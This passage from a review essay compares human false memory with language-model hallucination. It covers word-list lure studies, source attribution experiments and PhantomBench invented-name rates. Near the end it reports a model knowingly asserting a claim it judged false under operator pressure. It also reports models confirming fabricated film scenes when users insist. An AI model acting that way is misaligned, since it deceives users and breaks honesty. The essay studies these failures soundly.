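| Waldo | 52% | 34% | 58% | 33% |
| Fruit of the Loom logo | 50% | 32% | 55% | 40% |
| Mr. Monopoly | 57% | 26% | 54% | 43% |

The first 100 people's errors predicted those of the next 389 well, although Mr. Monopoly's lead shrank from 31 points to 11. Making this prediction required an earlier test of the same images, but no theory of why the errors happen. Most of the 40 images showed no such effect.

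Schemas, which are general expectations about how a kind of thing looks, explain some of the errors. People remember Curious George with a tail because monkeys usually have one, and Mr. Monopoly with a monocle because rich old men in cartoons often wear one, though neither character has these features. But many people also falsely remember a cornucopia, a horn-shaped basket, behind the fruit in the Fruit of the Loom logo. An ordinary schema for fruit should not suggest a cornucopia, because most people see fruit in bowls far more often.

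Prasad and Bainbridge also found no difference in where people looked, and in The Conversation's *New study seeks to explain the Mandela effect* they rule out color and brightness as explanations. Cosmos' *Probing false memories* reports that they collected the top 100 Google image results for each of the seven images to check whether people had seen wrong versions. Most of what people see is the correct version. Exposure to wrong versions may explain part of the effect, but people also make errors they are unlikely to have seen anywhere. Search results are an imperfect record of what someone saw as a child, so exposure is hard to exclude for any one image.

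People who had just seen the correct image still chose the wrong one a few minutes later, and people who drew the images from memory added the same wrong features. In both the original study and the repeat, confidence was a poor sign of accuracy for the affected images, and it matched accuracy better once those images were left out.

### Does a language model have anything to check?

A person in a list experiment may have a record of the episode to consult, but a model that answers from its parameters has no evident record of which text a fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as often oblivious to the sources of their knowledge.

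People and models differ less in general knowledge. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but cannot say where they learned it. Overclaiming and the visual Mandela effect are therefore closer to a model's situation than word-list experiments are. People can still sometimes recall the lesson, book or conversation where they learned a fact, and it is unclear whether a model can do anything similar.

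Training can supply such a link. Khalifa and colleagues gave each document in a synthetic collection its own identifier, trained a model to associate each identifier with its document's contents, and then taught the model to cite the identifiers. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) found that practice in connecting content with identifiers improved citation precision and recall by up to 32 percentage points over passive exposure. Both results show that a model's parameters can hold a usable record of sources, but not that ordinary training creates one.

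Other experiments test whether a model can report what happened earlier in a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models word pairs drawn from 36 lists of the "sleep" type. In some trials the model repeated the second word of a pair, and in others it supplied the word itself. It was then asked to identify where the word had come from. When the test followed immediately, the models identified their own words 100% of the time. But the words were still in their input, so the task was closer to looking something up than to remembering it.

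When the models worked through a whole block of pairs before the test and received no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the words they had read but only 38% of their own. A model could score well on the words it read without remembering their source, since always answering "external" would give it 100% on those words and zero on its own. One version of Gemma 3 27B came close to this, getting all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Most of the models had a d′ near zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.0 on the shorter blocks, so at least one model could tell the two sources apart.

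Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than scoring its replies. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) showed four models a short document, asked them factual questions, and then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, and uses them to process later text. Replacing or removing the document's part of the cache after the model answered never changed the reported source. Replacing the part for the question and answer with a copy from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document changed the reported source every time.

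The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left by the process of answering, not on rereading the document or judging the answer by its wording. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original report was as expected, and they could not tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. The trace also distinguishes only "document" from "own knowledge" and does not identify which training text the knowledge came from.

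Researchers have in effect given a language model a false memory of an intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they put an out-of-place word into an answer by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers added activity representing that word to the model's processing of the preceding text, it tended to accept the word as intended. Adding the activity after the word had no such effect, so the model's reply depended on its earlier internal state.

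To show that a model monitors the sources of its factual knowledge, researchers would have to remove every clue to the source from the content. They could train copies of a model on the same made-up facts, presenting each fact in a news report to half of the copies and in a textbook to the other half. They could then ask each copy where it had learned the facts, and also ask about statements that follow from them but appear in no document. A model with source monitoring should distinguish what it read from what it inferred, and altering the internal state behind that distinction should change its answers.

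Some behavior could look like source monitoring without being it. A model that says it read something on Wikipedia may be naming the most likely source, like the reader who credits the left-wing newspaper. A model that answers "I'm not sure" to most questions may only have a strict criterion for giving an answer. A model that rejects the Delta Air train crash may be reacting to an odd combination of words, without detecting that none of its training text describes such a crash.

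## Do language models make the same errors on word lists?

Several research groups have given the word-list test to language models, and the models mostly pass it. The researchers usually put the lists in the prompt and then ask whether particular words were on them. This tests recognition, so the results should be compared with people's false recognition, not their false recall.

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave six open models the lists in one message, then asked about 168 words one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 variants of the prompt. They mention 12 lists in their description but print 18 in their appendix, and 18 fits the number of questions better.

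Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words. The recognition test had 24 studied words and 24 others, including the eight lures. In one version, the model did arithmetic before the test, which did not affect its recognition of studied words.

| | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Studied words accepted |
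|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| People (1995, after arithmetic) | 72% | 16% | 65% |

For people, the "unrelated" figure is for lures whose lists they had not heard.

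Qwen 2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors came from a general bias towards "yes" rather than from the list's theme. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a weak version of the human error. The larger models in each family almost never did.

Cao and colleagues seem to overstate their findings when they conclude that GPT-4.1 is susceptible to false memories as people are. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the lures, or about one in each test of eight. Studying the related list raised acceptance by about 0.4 standard deviations in GPT-4.1 and about 1.6 in people, on the normal-curve scale used for d′. Two smaller models in the same study, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure.

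*The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B five times on each of the 24 lists from 1995 and also found no false alarms.

### Looking the word up

We can learn little about memory from these results, because the list is still in the prompt when the question comes. Most language models use attention, a step in which the model compares the token it is processing with every earlier token and draws information from the ones that match. If "sleep" is in the question and nowhere in the list, the model can detect that directly. A person would do equally well if they could keep the list during the test. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested could also repeat 50 random digits almost without error, while people manage about seven.

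Another problem with the classic lists is that models may recognize them. In pilot runs for *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the lists' missing words, presumably because the lists were in its training data. A model that recognizes the "sleep" list may also recognize that "sleep" is the word the list is meant to make it falsely recall. Zou therefore built new lists from free-association norms, while the other studies described here used published lists.

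Zou's agent kept a written memory, which it rewrote each night from the day's conversations. It took the word-list test on the last day and again after the final rewrite, and in 30 runs it never accepted a word missing from the list. Zou attributes this to the agent being unable to read back a word it never wrote down. The written memory could still hold falsehoods. In one condition, Zou changed details in 40% of the conversation turns before each rewrite. On questions where at least one correct copy of the answer survived alongside a changed one, the agent got 40% right, compared with 75% when nothing had been changed.

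Models can also make lookup errors when the prompt is long and the test items recombine parts of the listed ones. Cao and colleagues gave 980 made-up pairings of objects and locations to GPT-4.1, then asked about those pairings and 980 new ones made from the same parts. The model accepted 17% of the new pairings when each part had appeared in only one original pairing, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It accepted at least 97% of the original pairings in both cases. The increase fits global matching models, which predict that recombinations seem more familiar when their parts have occurred more often. The share of new pairings accepted also rose as the conversation grew, from 13% in the first batch of questions to 65% in the last.

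### Taking the lookup away

Researchers can remove the lookup in some newer hybrid models, which combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave such models a list of eight to ten words, then deleted the key-value cache that attention uses, leaving only the summary. They then asked whether the exact word "sleep" had been in the list.

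With both kinds of memory intact, all six models below rejected every lure. With only the summary, they gave these answers:

| | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Studied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

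This is much closer to the human pattern. Several models accepted lures nearly as often as studied words while rejecting most unrelated words, so the summary seems to preserve the list's theme better than its individual words.

Afendulev and colleagues also tested recombinations, such as "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". Qwen 3.5 4B, using only the summary, accepted 32% of these, compared with 18% when the list contained only the first part and 5% when it contained only the second. The effect was weaker than for themed lists, and the 27B model did not show it.

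Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the errors. The low rates for unrelated words suggest that most of the models were not simply making errors at random. Each run used 100 lists, but the published norms contain fewer than 100 lures, so the results rest on fewer distinct lures than the sample size suggests. The summary is still a record of the prompt, so this experiment does not test what a model learned in training.

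### False memory as geometry

One explanation for these errors is that memories organized by meaning place a lure close to the words on its list. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) argues that any system that retrieves items by closeness will therefore tend to accept lures. The paper tests this with BGE-large, which turns a text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and does not write answers.

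The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "bed" at (0.8, 0.6), "nap" at (0.8, −0.6), "sleep" at (1, 0) and "bicycle" at (0, 1). A simple memory of the list "bed, nap" is the average of its two embeddings, (0.8, 0). The cosine similarity to that average is 0.8 for "bed" and "nap", 1 for "sleep" and 0 for "bicycle". The threshold rule accepts any word whose similarity is at least θ. With θ at 0.7, it accepts "bed", "nap" and "sleep" and rejects "bicycle". Any θ low enough to accept the two studied words also accepts "sleep".

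Ray Barman and colleagues applied a threshold rule to the 24 lists from 1995. They tried thresholds (θ) from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82 because the rule then accepted no unrelated words. It still accepted 58.3% of the lures, which they compare with a human rate of about 55%.

### How good is the match?

The match is weak evidence because there were only 24 lures. The 58.3% rate is 14 of them, and 13 would have given 54.2%, so the match could be a coincidence.

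The 55% figure for people also appears to come from the wrong test. It is the false recall rate from the second of the 1995 experiments, but the threshold rule performs recognition. People falsely recognized 72% to 84% of the lures, which makes the gap 14 to 26 percentage points instead of three. But people also accepted some unrelated words, and a looser threshold would raise the rule's lure rate too. A better test would choose θ so that the rule accepts as many unrelated words as people do, and then compare acceptance rates for lures and studied words.

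Ray Barman and colleagues set the threshold so that the rule accepted no unrelated words. This is a reasonable convention, and they did not choose it to fit the human rate. But the threshold then depends on the single most similar unrelated word, so a different set of unrelated words could give a different result. They describe the full range of thresholds as more informative. Across much of that range, the rule accepted more lures than unrelated words, and this finding is more secure than the match with the human rate at 0.82.

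The two papers also give different thresholds. *The Price of Meaning* reports the same 58.3% for the same embedding model and lists, but at a threshold of 0.864. Both papers describe a search in steps of 0.01, which could not have produced 0.864. If both used the same rule, the results are compatible only when no lure's similarity falls between the two thresholds. But they may have calculated similarity differently, since only the later paper specifies a comparison with the list's average.

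The later paper also tested a memory that links similar items in a graph and uses a smaller embedding model, MiniLM. At a threshold of 0.82, this memory accepted five of 24 lures (20.8%). Ray Barman and colleagues attribute the difference to the thresholds and to how tightly each model clusters related words. The rate near 55% therefore applies to one embedding model at one setting and is not a necessary result of organizing memory by meaning. A keyword search accepted no lures, but it agreed with the similarity search on only 15.5% of queries.

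The rule could match people's overall rate exactly and still accept different lures. Ray Barman and colleagues report each lure's similarity to its list, but not whether that similarity predicts how often people accept the lure.

There is some evidence from people about which individual items they falsely recognize. *False memories from nowhere* describes an experiment with lists of invented words, whose similarity the researchers calculated from fragments of their spelling. People were more likely to falsely recognize an invented word the more similar it was to its list. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses such similarities to generate new lists.

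### What the theorem proves

*The Price of Meaning* includes a theorem about when a threshold can separate a lure from studied words. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that the memory accepts or rejects an item x using only a score of the form

f(x) = w · φ(x)

or a quantity that always rises with this score. Here φ(x) is the item's embedding and w is the direction that the query looks for. The second assumption is that the lure's embedding lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words' embeddings, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

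Suppose that every studied word exceeds the threshold τ by at least a margin m. If w has a length of at most 1, then

f(lure) ≥ τ + m − δ

The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so it is at least τ + m. Moving a distance δ away can lower the score by at most δ, so the memory must accept the lure if δ is smaller than m. If δ is zero, every threshold that accepts all the studied words also accepts the lure.

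In the two-number example, "sleep" is 0.2 away from the average of "bed" and "nap". If w is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5, both studied words score 0.8 and the margin is 0.3. The theorem guarantees "sleep" a score of at least 0.6, and its actual score is 1.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that false recall is inevitable. Cosine similarity in effect scales all embeddings to the same length, and the average of different embeddings of equal length is always shorter than they are. A lure that differs from every studied word therefore never has a δ of exactly zero, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

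That guarantee also conflicts with the reported data. Ray Barman and colleagues state that δ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures. If that were true at their reported threshold of 0.864, the rule would have accepted all 24, but it rejected ten. The theorem's conditions must therefore fail at that threshold for at least those ten lists. The researchers may have measured the margins at a lower threshold.

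The theorem does not imply that a language model will answer wrongly. Ray Barman and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to systems that can consult an exact record, and a list in the prompt is such a record. They report that lures were close to studied words in Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activity, yet the model rejected every lure. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no decisions about a supplied item, so it does not give the probability that a model will produce a particular name when writing an answer.

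### Knowledge stored in parameters

A model asked about the Delta Air train crash has no list in its prompt and must rely on its parameters. *The Price of Meaning* reports zero false alarms for "parametric" memory, but its methods section describes putting the word list in the prompt for that test too. The result is therefore not evidence about false memories of training data.

Another experiment in the paper does test stored knowledge. Ray Barman and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 14,267 factual questions without any documents, and counted the Wikipedia sentences similar to each question. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. They conclude that similar facts interfere with one another in the model's parameters. That is possible, but the groups of questions may differ in other ways,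 and a perfect score from such a small model suggests that the first group was tiny or unusual. The errors were also wrong answers about real things, which is different from accepting something that does not exist.

Models of human memory offer indirect support. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) trained networks on replayed memories and found that their reconstructions were distorted towards general expectations. So storing experience in parameters can produce errors of this kind, though these networks were not chatbots.

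People find an absent item more familiar when it resembles many known ones, and this is the part of the human finding most likely to carry over to language models. The effect appears in embeddings and in hybrid models without their lookup. But none of these experiments shows that resemblance to training data predicts which nonexistent entities a model will assert from its parameters, or that a model would accept them as readily as real ones.

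Researchers could test this by training a model on descriptions of many invented collections, each containing items associated with one missing item. They could then ask the model, without showing it the descriptions again, to list each collection's contents, and separately ask about the missing item and an unrelated one. Having written the descriptions, they could calculate each missing item's backward associative strength in advance. Zou plans to fine-tune a small open model on each day's conversations, which would at least move the memories from a written file into the parameters.

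## How often do models accept an invented name?

In tests where models were asked about invented names without any text to consult, they accepted anywhere from almost none of the names to almost all of them. The rate depends heavily on the model and the wording of the question.

### Earlier tests

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, built a test called FakeQAMPARI by taking list questions from the QAMPARI dataset and replacing each real subject with a made-up name that they had checked did not exist. One original prompt introduced a list of 25 manga by the comics artist Ryoichi Ikegami. The new version credited them to the invented "Haru Tanemura" and ended with "1." for the model to fill in the titles.

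Ivgi and colleagues counted list entries, so their figures describe the names that models produced, not how often a model accepted the name it was given. In Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data and method, invented entries made up about 15% of the output from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. The smaller models did not reject the artist more often; they filled their lists with repeated entries. No Pythia model abstained, but the prompt did little to encourage abstention because it promised 25 titles and started the numbering.

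*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Training data differ from model to model, but a nonexistent thing should be missing from all of them. Published test questions often end up in later training data, so Bang and colleagues generate new ones for each evaluation. Two evaluations therefore use different names, and their scores are comparable only if results are stable across sets of names.

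Jung and Gonen object that most earlier tests either cover few subjects or use names that a language model wrote. They built PhantomBench by recombining parts of real names instead.

### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen start with 17 collections of real names. Five contain medical, scientific or legal terms, and the other twelve contain what they call entities, mainly events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

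A program makes each fake term by replacing half the words of a real one. The replacement can be an invented word, made by cutting real words at common prefixes and endings and joining the pieces. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The replacement can also be an ordinary word from another term, as in "hemophilia lymphoma".

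Entities need a different method because their names usually combine a stock phrase with something distinctive. The program counts the word sequences in each category and treats frequent ones, such as "Battle for", as stock phrases. It then adds a less frequent one, such as "Wagner", to make a name like "Battle for Wagner".

This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen discarded 31,001 of them, more than a quarter, because the exact name appeared in their corpus. They then removed entities until no stock phrase appeared more than 20 times. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities, a total of 62,411 names.

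Two people rated a sample for plausibility on a five-point scale. Invented terms scored 3.9 and rare real terms 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Invented entities scored 3.7, against 4.3 for rare real ones, and also sounded less specific (2.6 against 3.6). Some are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Clumsy names are easier for a model to reject, and Jung and Gonen did find that models accepted more plausible names somewhat more often. The acceptance rates they report for invented entities may therefore be lower than they would be for carefully constructed names.

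### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

Each name goes into four kinds of question. One is directly about whether the thing exists. The other three are about what it means, when it happened or originated, and where. These three assume that the thing exists, and linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained. On 120 sample answers, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Six mid-sized open models answered questions about all 62,411 names, with these hallucination rates:

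| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
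| Mean of the six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Each of the 17 collections counts equally in these averages, although one medical collection supplied 45% of the names.

Models accepted invented names about twice as often when asked what the name means (33.4%) as when asked whether it exists (16.2%). Excluding Gemma 3, the average rate for the other five models still rose from 10.2% to 22.8%. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when the question presupposes that the thing exists.

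That can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates and places carry the same presupposition. Llama 3.1 8B described an invented thing in only 1.4% of its answers about dates, but said that it existed in 10.0% of its answers to the direct question. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place has to be fairly specific, while a meaning can be almost anything. This fits their finding that models abstained less on questions about a term's etymology, uses or related terms, which can also be answered in many ways, than on questions about dates and places. The scoring probably contributes too, since a reply that a term has no particular date counts as an abstention.

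The kind of name also matters, but differently for each model. When asked for a meaning, the six models accepted 47% of the invented disease names on average, the highest rate among the 17 collections. The lowest was 22%, for a small medical collection that includes made-up single words such as "Clutterine". But Llama 3.1 8B accepted 38% of the diseases and 5% of the festivals, whereas Qwen 3 8B accepted 18% of the diseases and 33% of the festivals. A forecaster who had learned from one of these models which kinds of name are risky would have ranked diseases and festivals in the wrong order for the other.

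A model with a low rate in the table may still make other false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or nonexistent content in 11 of them (17.2%). With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 28%. If 17.2% held for Llama 3.1 8B, about 16% of all its answers would reject the supplied name and then assert something else that is untrue, which would be twice as many as the answers that accept the name.

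### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on smaller samples, usually one of 1,060 terms and one of 1,200 entities. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better up to 14 billion parameters, as one might expect, because they know more real names and so should notice an unfamiliar one. Averaged over the four questions and both samples, the rate fell from 21.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 13.2% at 4 billion, 8.9% at 8 billion and 7.0% at 14 billion, but then rose to 18.3% at 32 billion.

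Most of that rise came from questions that presuppose existence. When asked where an invented entity was or took place, the 14-billion-parameter model gave an answer 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43%. When asked whether the entity existed, they answered yes only 3.5% and 8% of the time, respectively.

Llama showed a similar jump, from 8.2% with 8 billion parameters to 21.7% with 70 billion. But those two models come from different releases, so their training differs as well as their size. Pythia is a cleaner comparison and also suggests that larger models invent more, but it is weak evidence about assistants that have learned to decline. Overall, the evidence does not support a simple rule that larger models invent more or less.

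Models that write out their reasoning before answering did badly on most questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B averaged 46.6%, and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 48.7% on its low reasoning setting. On that setting, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but gave a place for 73% of the invented terms when asked where they came from. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because the models without reasoning are different models, and one of them, Gemma 3 12B, did worse than either.

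More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose average acceptance rate fell to 35.6% on the medium setting. But Jung and Gonen could count only answers the model finished within the length limit, and it finished just 25% of its answers about where a term came from. If every unfinished answer had accepted the name, the rate would have improved for only one of the eight combinations of question and sample, the meaning of terms, and only barely. On the high setting, the model finished so few answers that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

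Extra training in a specialist field had mixed effects on invented terms from that field:

| | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | 90.1% | 47.2% |
| Medicine: Mistral 7B and BioMistral 7B | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| Law: Mistral 7B and SaulLM 7B | 63.8% | 89.7% |

The two specialist models that got worse resemble the self-described experts who claimed to know "annualized credit", while MedGemma resembles the true experts, who overclaimed less. The parallel is loose because nobody measured how much each model had learned about its field. It still gives a hospital or law firm reason to doubt that a specialist model will recognize a bogus term.

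### Do cautious models also decline on real names?

Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about common real names, which occur at least 500 times in their corpus, to check whether models were declining indiscriminately. Most models were selective, abstaining far more often on the invented names. But Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models also declined more often on the common names than other models did, so their low hallucination rates are probably due partly to a greater general reluctance to answer.

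Some of that caution is reasonable. When models abstained on a common name, they often treated the thing as real and said that the requested detail did not apply or was not known, which is a sensible reply to a question about where an ordinary scientific term was discovered.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the reverse problem in an audit of a language model that runs on users' devices. The model declined to answer only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it went along with 69.1% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as one about a property of something nonexistent. Three other small models went along with between 7% and 26%. If challenging a false premise counts as a hit and declining an answerable question counts as a false alarm, the audited model's d′ is about 2.0, the same as for the two hypothetical models in the first section. Its errors may therefore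 come more from a very lenient criterion than from an inability to notice false premises, although the d′ estimate relies on a single refusal among the 150 answerable questions.

Jung and Gonen also collected rare real names, which occur no more than 15 times in the corpus. The models responded to these much as they did to invented names. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two samples (terms and entities), abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare names and 0.306 with those for common names.

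The way models abstained was similar too. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a typing error, or asking for context. They then measured the distance between two sets of abstentions as

D(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p₅ − q₅|)

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the five types in one set and q₁ to q₅ the shares in the other. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no type in common. Between invented and rare names the median distance was 0.09, and between invented and common names it was 0.43.

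Jung and Gonen propose using invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones, which are hard to test because someone has to know the right answers. That seems reasonable for estimating how often a model will decline. It is less useful for estimating errors, because a model may answer correctly about a rare name but can never correctly describe an invented thing. It is also undesirable for a model to handle rare and invented names alike, because it is then treating some real things as nonexistent or some nonexistent things as real.

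The correlation of 0.777 does not help predict which individual names a model will accept. Each of the 64 points is a rate over about a thousand names, such as Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate when asked where an entity took place. If each model accepted names at random, but at its own fixed rate for rare and invented names alike, the correlation would be close to 1 and no one could predict which names a model would accept. Since the models' average rates on invented names run from about 7% to 73%, differences between models probably account for much of the correlation. The 64 points are also not independent, because each model contributes eight.

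### When the user insists

A presupposition is stronger when it comes during a friendly conversation. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) talked to 12 models about the 1,000 top-rated films on IMDb. They first confirmed that the model knew the film, then asked about its favorite character and scene. Next they asked the question in the paper's title and, if necessary, added that they meant the scene with an explicit reference to Hitler.

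About 11.6% of these films really do refer to Hitler. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 40.9% of the films after one nudge and in 53.3% after up to two, so at least 29% of the films drew a false confirmation after just one nudge. One was *Good Will Hunting*, for which GPT made up a plausible scene. According to *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news release from RIT, which led the work, a model asked directly whether that film mentions Hitler will most likely say no. The invented scenes tended to mix accurate facts about Hitler with the film's characters, which makes them harder to doubt.

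In the main part of the study, each model wrote two true and two false statements about every film and about 1,000 novels. It then judged the statements without seeing its original labels. Leaving aside "I don't know" answers, these were the results for films:

| | Confirmed a Hitler scene after one nudge | After up to two nudges | Judged its own statements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 93.4% |
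| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

Finally, the researchers inserted each model's own false statements into a conversation with it. Claude was the most resistant, and GPT and Grok were moderately resistant. RIT reports that Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the statements nearly half the time. GPT-5 was the best of the five at recognizing its own falsehoods and Claude was only fourth, so a model's ability to spot false statements did not determine whether it accepted them. Forecasting what a model will accept requires considering both its knowledge and how readily it contradicts a user.

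Claude had a low rate, but it apparently missed at least a fifth of the real references, since it confirmed a scene in fewer films than actually have one. The figures are approximate because Dutta and colleagues used another language model to classify the replies, and its agreement with human labels was good but not excellent (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

Milder pressure can also have an effect. The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate* reports on Phare, a benchmark that tested models from early 2025. Openings such as "I am 100% sure that" made some models up to 15% less likely to correct a false claim. Asking for brief answers lowered resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, probably because explaining why a question is mistaken takes more words than answering it. Several Claude models barely changed in either case.

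### Newer models

Since then, models from at least some developers have become more likely to push back. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes a benchmark of nonsensical questions. Until late 2025, models from every developer accepted at least half the prompts, but Claude models then began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes the benchmark's second version, which tested more than 80 models on 100 such questions. Arena attributes the difference to training choices, not to scale or reasoning. This fits the PhantomBench results, in which scale and reasoning had uneven effects.

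Google's models have not improved steadily on PhantomBench. Averaged over the four questions and both samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 23.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16.2%, and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash 21.4%. When asked what an invented term meant, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it 41.6% of the time, but when asked whether the term existed, it said yes only 6.3% of the time. This gap is not confined to small or old models.

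*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found more caution about invented researchers, company founders, prizewinners and papers. The most capable models almost always declined to say they recognized them, and most errors came from smaller open models. The study's recognition scores for invented people were at most 0.02, but this is not evidence of caution, because the scores credit only facts that a judge can verify. A model that confidently made up a life story would also score near zero.

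Invented papers scored higher, at 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic and venue well enough that the judge cannot always refute the guess.

Evidence on the Claude models of 2026 comes largely from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. In April, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on questions with false premises. The model responded honestly to 80.0% of them, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

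Results for models released since July come from AA-Omniscience, a set of questions about real facts that models answer without searching. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions count as zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 but a 6% higher rate of hallucination. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and that the two net scores were about equal. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that an earlier related model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first on this test for recall but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it should have declined.

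These models have more factual knowledge than their predecessors but are also more likely to answer. Greater knowledge should lead them to accept fewer invented names, while being more likely to answer should lead them to accept more, so their results on questions about real facts aren't enough to determine how many they would accept.

According to the September card, when operator instructions pushed Mythos 5.1 to support a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, it sometimes did so even though it had noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false. It complied partly because it considered the request harmless. A model might accept an invented name for the same reason, and even a perfect test of its knowledge would then miss the error.

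### What web search changes

All the PhantomBench rates are for models without web access. A model that can search can look for the name in a record outside its parameters, and an empty result is a good reason to abstain.

Jung and Gonen still expect the problem to persist in three situations. A search for a rare name may find a few pages but not enough to answer the question, so the model fills in the rest from its parameters. In languages with less material online, an empty result is weak evidence that a thing doesn't exist. And some users can't let a model search at all because of privacy, security or cost. These include hospitals and national security agencies, where errors matter most.

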